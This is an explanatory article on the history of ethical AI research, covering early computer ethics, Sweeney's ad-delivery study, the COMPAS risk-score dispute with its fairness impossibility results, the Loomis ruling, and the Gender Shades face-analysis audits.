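# Ethical AI as a field of research and policy, and how revelations of harm shaped its agenda

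## What ethical AI is and what existed before 2016

Ethical AI is the research and policy effort to identify, prevent and remedy wrongs that people and organisations do with artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many writers use "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" to mean much the same thing. Its usual subjects are software that treats some groups worse than others, loss of privacy, decisions that nobody can explain, and who is responsible for a system's mistakes. Most of its conferences, company teams and official documents date from after 2015, but the worries behind them go back to the 1940s.

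"Ethical AI" refers to three things that are easily confused. The first is a research community with its own conferences. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) names FAccT and AIES, both founded in 2018, as the two main ones. The second is a set of policy documents, mostly guidelines, in which companies, ministries or professional bodies list principles that AI should meet, such as fairness or transparency. These principles are not legally binding. The third is a corporate function, made up of the boards, review teams and staff that companies set up to check their own products.

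Ethics work inside companies can develop quite separately from academic research. When Google entered talks to buy the British AI company DeepMind in 2013, DeepMind's founders insisted that Google create an internal ethics board. Peter Asaro, a media scholar and campaigner against autonomous weapons, describes this in *The Rise of AI Ethics*, an essay excerpted in Public Seminar. Google said little about the board, but leaks suggested that it had met and that one member was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines. Asaro infers from this that the board dealt with distant dangers rather than Google's advertising business. Google therefore had an ethics board years before the research community had a regular conference, but outsiders could learn almost nothing from it.

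Asaro doubts that AI ethics is a coherent field. He sees a mix of perspectives that different groups have labelled "AI ethics" to suit their interests, and he thinks much of it concerns social justice more than individual ethics. Birhane and colleagues treat it as a field, but they also find competing and sometimes contradictory aims in it. Any account of where ethical AI came from should therefore consider that researchers, governments and companies may each have had their own reasons to take it up.

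### What a machine-learning system learns

Most of the disputes concern machine learning. Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer writes, but in machine learning the programmer supplies many past cases with known outcomes, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for past outcomes from bad ones. An organisation then applies the result to new people.

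Asaro gives the example of a system that decides what salary to offer a new employee. Suppose a firm has paid men $60,000 and women $54,000 for the same work. A system trained on the firm's payroll makes its smallest errors if it predicts $54,000 for the next woman. That prediction accurately reflects what the firm has paid in the past, but the firm continues the pay gap if it treats the prediction as a recommendation and offers her that salary.

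Deleting the column marked "sex" or "race" often does not help, because other columns carry the same information. In a segregated city, for example, a postal code is a good predictor of race. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed in 2013 that a program could infer users' ethnicity, religion, political views and sexual orientation from their Facebook "likes" alone. Prejudice can also enter the data after a system goes into use, if the system keeps learning from what its users click.

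### Computer ethics and machine ethics

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), wrote in 1948 that computing machines had "unheard-of importance for good and for evil". Two years later he warned that a small group of people might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, quotes both passages and notes that Wiener compared the machines to the atomic bomb. Wiener based his warnings on what the machines could do, as there had been no computer scandal to respond to.

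The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966. The name "computer ethics" appeared around 1980. Müller says the philosopher Deborah Johnson was probably the first to use it, in 1978, while others credit Walter Maner, who used it to mean ethical problems that computers create, transform or make worse. In 1985 Johnson published the first textbook, and James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, published the essay "What is Computer Ethics?". From then on, computer ethics could be called a small discipline, concerned mostly with privacy, the power that information gives, and the duties of computer professionals.

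Discriminatory systems were already in use by then. Birhane and colleagues recall that Kansas City police began using a computer in the 1960s to help decide where to send officers. Its data included the race of people arrested and the number of crimes in each area, and its use led to heavier surveillance of the city's Black residents. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had helped automate American banking, argued that computers had from the start helped preserve existing power when society might otherwise have changed. Harm of this kind predates the field of ethical AI by decades, so its existence alone cannot explain why the field formed when it did.

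The work closest to today's concerns is "Bias in Computer Systems", which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. It offered a usable theory of bias twenty years before the scandals that made the problem famous. They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they sorted bias by its source. Preexisting bias, as in the salary system above, comes from society's institutions and attitudes. Technical bias comes from hardware limits or design choices. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected.

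Machine ethics, which Moor promoted in a 2006 article, instead studied whether machines could make ethical decisions themselves. Researchers considered whether a programmer could encode a moral theory, or whether a computer could carry out the calculations that utilitarianism demands. Some also asked whether a sufficiently advanced system should have rights. Asaro counts machine ethics as one root of AI ethics. It reached the public in the 2010s, when tests of self-driving cars revived the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save several, but it offered little to people whose loan applications a scoring program had rejected.

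The field stayed small. As of 2022, Müller could find no paper on digital ethics in any of five leading philosophy journals, and he compares practical fields like it to a "poor and slightly embarrassing cousin" of traditional philosophy. Until about 2017, almost all specialists in digital ethics worked at institutions on the margins of philosophy. Müller dates the first conference on the ethics of AI to 2012.

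AI researchers paid it little attention either. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading conferences and journals for 28 words such as "ethics", "moral", "privacy", "security" and "law", and removed matches unrelated to ethics by hand. At NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences, their yearly counts add up to 16 matches in 6,509 titles over three decades. At AAAI, a large general AI conference, there were six matches in 2011, three in 2015 and twelve in 2016. The rate was higher in 2011 than in 2016, at 1.9 per hundred titles against 1.7, because the 2011 meeting was smaller.

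However, the word list includes "fooling" and "workforce" but not "fairness", "transparency" or "discrimination", so it would miss many of the papers that founded the new field. The counts also leave out workshops, as Prates and colleagues acknowledge, and the field started at a workshop. The counts are good evidence that the main programmes of these conferences had little room for ethics, but not that nobody was working on it.

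### Early warnings, 2013 to 2015

Adam Tanner, a colleague of the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, typed her name into a search engine to find one of her papers and saw an ad that read "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had never been arrested. When Tanner, who is white, searched for his own name, he got an ad from the same company, Instant Checkmate, that did not mention arrest. After some hours of searching, he guessed that the difference was race. Sweeney writes on the web page for her study that she did not believe him and set out to test the idea properly.

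For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) used 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies. She searched for 2,184 full names of real people with those first names, both on google.com and on the news site reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google. Her Reuters figures add up to 291 of 488 Instant Checkmate ads containing the word "arrest" for black-identifying names (60 percent) and 308 of 638 for white-identifying names (48 percent). Her much-repeated finding that a black-identifying name was 25 percent more likely to draw an arrest ad comes from the ratio of those two shares.

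Individual names differed far more than the averages. For example, 18 of 21 ads for DeShawn mentioned arrest, compared with 6 of 26 for Jill. Some names broke the pattern, with arrest mentioned in 38 of 47 ads for Dustin, a mostly white name, and 11 of 37 for Aisha, a mostly Black one. Ads mentioning arrest appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

Sweeney could show the disparity but not its cause. Instant Checkmate told her that it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. If that was true, Sweeney suggested, the bias may have come from people clicking on arrest ads more often when the name sounded Black, or how Google stored ads for quick delivery may have played a part. Google and Instant Checkmate both denied racial profiling, according to Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online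 advertising placement*. The BBC, NBC and other outlets covered the study. By late March 2013 the ads no longer appeared on Reuters, though Sweeney still found them on other sites.

The next controversy began with Facebook's own publication, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), which reported an experiment on 689,003 users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some of their friends' emotional posts from the News Feed, the page where users see what friends have shared. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative words.

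The effect was tiny, but people objected to the lack of consent. The researchers relied on Facebook's general data policy, which every user accepts when opening an account. Within weeks the journal's editor, Verma (2014), wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the practice may not have been fully consistent with the principle of informed consent. He also explained that nobody had broken a rule, because the American standard for research on human subjects did not bind Facebook as a private company, and Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its own review programme did not cover an experiment that Facebook ran for internal purposes.

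In 2015 Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by subject, labelled Black people as gorillas. Anyone could see the fault from a single mislabelled picture, without statistics. Prates and colleagues use the case as one of their two examples of racial bias in algorithms.

### The 2014 workshop and the origin story

By then a research community had begun to form, partly through the White House. In January 2014, in a speech on reforming electronic surveillance, President Obama asked his adviser John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of "big data". The speech followed a year of argument over what the intelligence agencies collected. The resulting report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), covered much more than spying. It listed unequal treatment of disadvantaged groups and decisions lost in "an impenetrable set of algorithms" among the most serious problems, and used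 the ads Sweeney had studied as an example of discrimination.

On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop at the NIPS conference in Montreal. Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), presented the workshop as a response to the White House report's call for technical work against discrimination. They asked how a system could stay accurate without discriminating, what "fairness" should mean as a formal property, and how to test whether existing systems comply with a policy. The workshop took place more than a year before ProPublica, an American newsroom, published its 2016 investigation of software that scores criminal defendants.

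Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist then writing a book on the subject, described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Michael Tschantz reported that he and Anupam Datta had set up browsers as fake users, identical except for sex, and that Google had shown the "men" far more ads for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. Sorelle Friedler and two co-authors had devised a precise test for whether a data set still revealed race after the obvious columns were removed. As one remedy, they proposed ranking people within their own group and using only that rank. O'Neil recognised this as affirmative action and approved of it.

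O'Neil wrote that when she took up these questions in 2011, nobody else was thinking about them, as far as she knew. Friedman and Nissenbaum had addressed them fifteen years earlier, so her remark mostly shows how little of the older work had reached people in the data industry. In her notes on how to persuade policymakers, she wrote that the workshop's participants agreed they needed examples of their own, because "people respond to stories, especially to stories with innocent victims that have been wronged". She added that they were looking for such examples. Benthall's _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ recounts how the workshop and several others like it later fed into the conference now called FAccT.

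In the usual story of the field's origin, by contrast, journalists, researchers and employees first revealed that AI systems were doing harm, and a field and its rules followed. Birhane and colleagues give a version of this story, writing that "grave failures" of deployed systems, brought to light by landmark studies and books, made the importance of AI ethics evident. Sweeney's study fits the story fairly well, since it reached a White House report within about fifteen months and that report helped to prompt the workshop. The people looking for victims' stories in Montreal fit it badly, because they already had their research questions and wanted revelations to win an audience for them.

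Müller's rival explanation is that technology drives ethics. Computer ethics became a discipline around when computers moved from laboratories into offices and homes. By the same logic, the spread of machine learning in the 2010s would have produced a field of AI ethics with or without scandals. Revelations of harm would then not have created the field, but they might have determined which harms it studied and how quickly governments acted. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing what researchers, companies and lawmakers were doing before each revelation with what they changed afterwards.

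## The COMPAS risk score, 2016: how an investigation made fairness a research problem

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to commit another crime. The American company Northpointe, which renamed itself equivant in 2017, developed it in 1998 and added a score for recidivism (reoffending) in 2000. By 2018 officials had used it on more than a million people, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

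An official fills in a 137-item questionnaire using the defendant's criminal file and an interview. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* cites items such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS then compares the defendant with people who have similar histories and gives scores from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). Northpointe keeps the formula secret. A separate part of the COMPAS report covers needs such as housing, work and addiction treatment.

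According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), probation and parole departments first used risk assessment tools to plan supervision and treatment, and judges later began using them for sentencing. Reformers encouraged their use. The American Bar Association, for example, urged states to adopt risk assessment, partly because low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend if they serve time alongside high-risk ones. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

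### What ProPublica measured

While US attorney general, Eric Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether risk scores were biased. The commission had no such study under way when ProPublica decided to do its own. ProPublica published its story, "Machine Bias", on 23 May 2016 and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored by Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records running to April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found errors in just under 4 percent. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates.

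To calculate error rates, the reporters used the 7,214 people with at least two years of records and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts give the following error rates for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
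| Flagged (medium or high score) | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| False positive rate: flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

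When ProPublica raised the cutoff, which some critics thought too low, and counted only high scores as flags, the ratio of the false positive rates rose to about three to one. Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found that, among people who had not reoffended, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

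ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who examined a rival risk score among 532 men in a work-release programme. The score wrongly classed 42.7 percent of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of the white men, and Whiteacre urged prisons to run the same check on their own scores. Few researchers seem to have followed this up. Sarah Desmarais, who with Jay Singh reviewed the research published before March 2013, told ProPublica she could find no substantial set of American studies on racial bias in risk scores. Whiteacre's finding was ten years old by 2016, but it had not reached a national audience, and no public data set accompanied it.

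### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe analysed ProPublica's data itself. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that its scores are racially biased. It argued that the right test is whether flagged Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, a property statisticians call predictive parity. COMPAS does well by that test, with 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants reoffending. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists who also criticised "Machine Bias", found that COMPAS passed a test of a closely related property called calibration, which requires that people with the same score, say 7, reoffend equally often whatever their race.

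ProPublica stood by its finding. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters conceded that a separate analysis had overlapping time intervals for four of 10,985 defendants, a mistake that did not affect the results. The two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which ones show whether a score is fair.

Each had a reasonable case. If a score of 7 meant a 60 percent chance of reoffending for one racial group and 40 percent for another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Calibration removes that reason. But a defendant who will not reoffend has an interest in not getting a high score by mistake, and in Broward County that mistake was about twice as common for Black defendants as for white defendants.

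### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two standards conflict as a matter of arithmetic. Her result uses four quantities, each of which can differ between groups:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score does not flag.
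- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are (1 − FNR) × *pN* correct flags. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

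FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are identical. But *p*/(1 − *p*) is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so its false positive rate must be higher. An example with two invented groups of 1,000 people shows the size of the effect.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
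| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Precision (PPV) | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| Miss rate (FNR) | 200/500 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

The score works the same way for both groups, in that its flags are equally reliable and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in Group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, because Group A has more reoffenders. The group therefore receives more flags, including more wrong ones, and those wrong flags fall on fewer non-reoffenders.

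In the Broward County data, the miss rates differed too. Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity splits the gap into three factors. The difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate 1.63 times the white one. The lower miss rate among Black defendants multiplies this by 1.38, and the slightly higher precision of their flags multiplies it by 0.85. The product is 1.91, the ratio that ProPublica reported. Some gap is therefore unavoidable if precision is to be equal, but its size also depends on where Northpointe and the courts set the cutoff between low and medium risk.

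Chouldechova considers three ways to change the balance. One is to keep precision equal and bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one, but COMPAS would then miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. Another is to equalise the miss rates and accept unequal false positive rates. The third, which she prefers in at least some cases, is to let precision differ so that both error rates can match, for instance by using a different cutoff for each race. This resembles the within-group ranking that Friedler and her co-authors had proposed at the Montreal workshop. The drawback is that two people with the same score can get different treatment because of their race.

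How much the choice matters depends on what happens to people flagged as high risk. If a high score brings extra help, a false positive may do little harm. If it brings a harsher penalty, Chouldechova shows that the average penalty for Black non-reoffenders exceeds that for white non-reoffenders by the size of the added penalty times the difference in false positive rates. At ProPublica's rates, a rule that adds one year in jail for every flag would keep Black non-reoffenders in jail about two and a half months longer, on average, than white ones.

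### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

About four months after "Machine Bias", Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) published a more general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They dropped the cutoff, treated the scores themselves as probabilities, and set three conditions. First, scores must be calibrated within each group, so that about 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. Second, people who do not reoffend must have the same average score in both groups. Third, the same must hold for people who do reoffend.

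They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1.

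Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can be met even approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's own estimates, so replacing software with people does not avoid the conflict. The theorem does not settle who was right about COMPAS, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one definition of fairness over another.

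### Comparing COMPAS with lay people

In 2018, Julia Dressel, an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and the computer scientist Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicts any better than people without training. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them short descriptions of real Broward County defendants. Each description gave seven facts, including age, sex and criminal history. The participants' pooled answers were right for 67 percent of defendants, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both sets of predictions showed large racial disparities. Dressel and Farid also matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a formula that used only age and number of prior convictions.

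In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that COMPAS does not use 137 inputs to predict reoffending, because most of the items measure needs, and that the study had no independent validation sample. The point about inputs corrects a common description of the program, but it does not show that COMPAS is more accurate than the participants were.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) presented a stronger challenge. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether it was right, which gave them a chance to learn, but judges rarely get such feedback. Lin and colleagues first repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, with people right in 64 percent of cases and COMPAS in 65 percent. They then had participants predict rearrest for violent crime, which is much rarer. COMPAS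 was right in 89 percent of cases, while people were right in 83 percent with feedback and only 60 percent without it, because they greatly overestimated the risk.

That 89 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because only 11 percent of the defendants in that sample were rearrested for violence. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would score about as well. Rankings give a better test. Using records from a southwestern state, Lin and colleagues measured what percentage of the people who later returned to prison were in the half judged riskiest. A random half would contain 50 percent of them. The half picked by participants who had detailed information and no feedback contained 58 percent, and the half with the highest scores on LSI-R, a competitor of COMPAS, contained 74 percent.

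Together, the two studies suggest that a short formula does as well as COMPAS on the Broward data, and that risk tools can still beat unaided people in conditions closer to a courtroom. Neither compared COMPAS with actual judges. The comparison with lay people also matters legally, because American courts may exclude expert testimony that tells lay people nothing they could not work out themselves. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several commentators have used Dressel and Farid's result to argue that risk tools are no more accurate than lay people, but it defends expert testimony about risk as potentially helpful because people tend to overestimate the risk of violence.

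### A benchmark and its critics

The idea of measuring fairness predated the dispute over COMPAS. Researchers in educational testing had long used calibration to check exams for bias, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proposed formal definitions of fairness for algorithms in 2012, and the organisers of the 2014 workshop had raised the same question. ProPublica added a case in which a system that courts were using was fair by one plausible definition and unfair by another. Chouldechova, Kleinberg and colleagues, and a team led by Sam Corbett-Davies all responded within about nine months and reached versions of the same conclusion. Fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare outcomes or errors across groups, became a subject with its own theorems.

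ProPublica also put its data and calculations online, so anyone could test a new method on data from real defendants. Barenstein (2019) reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that a growing number of studies used the files to compare definitions of fairness. He also found an important data error in the two-year files, which researchers had been using for three years. Birhane and colleagues reviewed papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences for 2018 to 2021 and found that the COMPAS investigation was among the works cited most often.

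Birhane and colleagues think this success narrowed the question. Many papers mentioned the investigation only in passing, or used the data to train a fairer predictor, without examining why police and courts treat some people as more likely to offend. One paper, for example, proposed a statistical test of fairness and demonstrated it on the COMPAS data without discussing the justice system that produced the data. By contrast, Fogliato and colleagues studied racial bias in the arrest records that risk tools depend on, and Krafft and colleagues designed an auditing toolkit with community organisers and people who had experienced marginalisation.

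The arrest records are a serious problem for both sides of the original dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe wanted to know who had committed another crime but could only count who had been caught. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, a score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests will overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. The false positive rates would be unreliable too, because some people ProPublica counted as non-reoffenders did reoffend. No fairness metric can detect these errors from the arrest data alone.

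Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, goes further and argues that courts should abolish such tools. COMPAS does not take race as an input, but poverty, past discrimination and neighbourhood all affect a person's chance of reoffending, and all differ by race in the United States. Mühlhoff calls the resulting difference in scores first-degree bias, which remains even if every prediction is correct. He calls unequal error rates second-degree bias and doubts that engineers can fix even these, because a court learns of its mistake when a released person commits a crime but can hardly learn that someone it kept in prison would not have committed one. This is true of people who stay in prison, but most of the Broward County defendants were free long enough for ProPublica to count the false positives, so outsiders can sometimes measure errors that the system's operators do not.

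Chouldechova draws the opposite conclusion. She warns against giving up data-driven tools "on the basis of negative headlines" and points to a large literature in which such tools predict better than professionals do. Better accuracy is a good reason to prefer a score to a judge's guess if the court must estimate risk anyway, but it does not address Mühlhoff's objection to punishing or detaining anyone on the basis of predicted risk. Most work with the COMPAS data took the prediction task as given, so it could do little to resolve that disagreement.

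### State v. Loomis and the use of scores since

The main legal test of COMPAS began before ProPublica published its investigation. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence was or whether an offender went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when he ruled out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences that included six years of confinement.

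Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score judged him by the behaviour of a group, and it took his sex into account. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

On 13 July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, and that his sentence could stand because other factors independently supported it. The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the court also required warnings about the tool's limitations to accompany the scores, and cited "Machine Bias" in its ruling. Equivant's *Wisconsin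 vs. Loomis* presented the same decision as unanimous permission to keep using the company's product. Both descriptions are accurate. The required warnings caution judges about the scores but do not let defendants inspect the formula.

The case began before the investigation, which can therefore explain only part of this. The court heard oral argument on 5 April 2016, seven weeks before "Machine Bias" appeared, and Loomis had based his challenge on secrecy, individual treatment and sex rather than on unequal error rates between races. ProPublica's findings reached the court in time to add to its reasons for caution.

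Courts kept using risk scores after the *Loomis* ruling and the research that followed. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that judges, prison authorities and parole boards routinely used them, and that risk assessment was central to a recent federal prison reform law. In 2025 Mühlhoff was still arguing for the abolition of COMPAS. In September 2026 a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published *Critical Case Studies*, which applies the task force's decision framework to several AI tools and hypothetical uses in criminal justice. Such a framework can help an agency decide whether to adopt a tool, but unlike the warnings in *Loomis*, it does not bind any court.

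## Gender Shades, 2018: how an audit of face analysis changed products and laws

ProPublica could test COMPAS only after it obtained the scores through a public records request. Face analysis software was easier to test. By 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which uses the brand name Face++, sold it online to any app developer, so an outsider could submit photographs and check the results. An algorithmic audit is a structured test of this kind that compares a system's results across groups of people. Sweeney's searches for arrest ads were an early example.

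Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, carried out the audit with Timnit Gebru, who then worked at Microsoft Research and later left Google in a public dispute. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Buolamwini (2019) describes an earlier experience with software that did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

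### A benchmark of parliamentarians

Developers test face software on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of photographs with known answers. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined who appeared in existing benchmarks. In IJB-A, which its makers had designed to be geographically diverse, 80 percent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for guessing sex and age, 86 percent had lighter skin. A product could therefore fail on most darker-skinned women and still score well on either benchmark.

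Gender Shades built its own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments had a high share of women, and the populations of the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour.

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. A dermatologist assigned the final labels, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is coarse for this purpose, since three of its six types can describe people seen as white. The researchers labelled each person male or female from names, titles and appearance, because the products offered only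 those two answers.

In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested whether each product correctly classified every person as male or female. The table shows the share of each subgroup that the products misclassified.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the benchmark | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
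| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's product misclassified the gender of roughly 94 of 270 darker-skinned women and one of 385 lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Gebru looked at each skin type separately, the error rate for one group of women reached 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The three products' overall accuracy, between 88 and 94 percent, hid these differences. Comparing results by skin type or sex alone hid them too. Face++, for example, did very well on darker-skinned men, and almost all of its errors were on women.

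Differences between the countries' photographs cannot account for the whole gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately checked the results for the 437 South African members, whose portraits were of consistent quality and who included 91 people with lighter skin. Among them, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The audit did not establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

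### The follow-up audit

Auditors had often withheld the names of the vendors they tested. Buolamwini and Gebru published the names, but first sent the paper to the three companies privately, on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. Security researchers similarly report a software flaw privately before they announce it. The New York Times covered the findings on 9 February 2018, and two weeks later Buolamwini presented them at the first FAccT conference. IBM released a new version of its product within 66 days, Microsoft within 189 and Megvii within 190.

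For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits, which no company had yet received. They added Rekognition, which Amazon was promoting to police, and a product from Kairos, a small company whose founder had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

| | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
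| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Their results resembled those of the named companies a year earlier, and Raji and Buolamwini concluded that public naming had pushed the named companies to improve. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured those two in 2017 and they may have been improving as well. The size of the improvement also depends on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, against the 17 percent in the table, because it counted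 only answers its software gave with more than 99 percent confidence.

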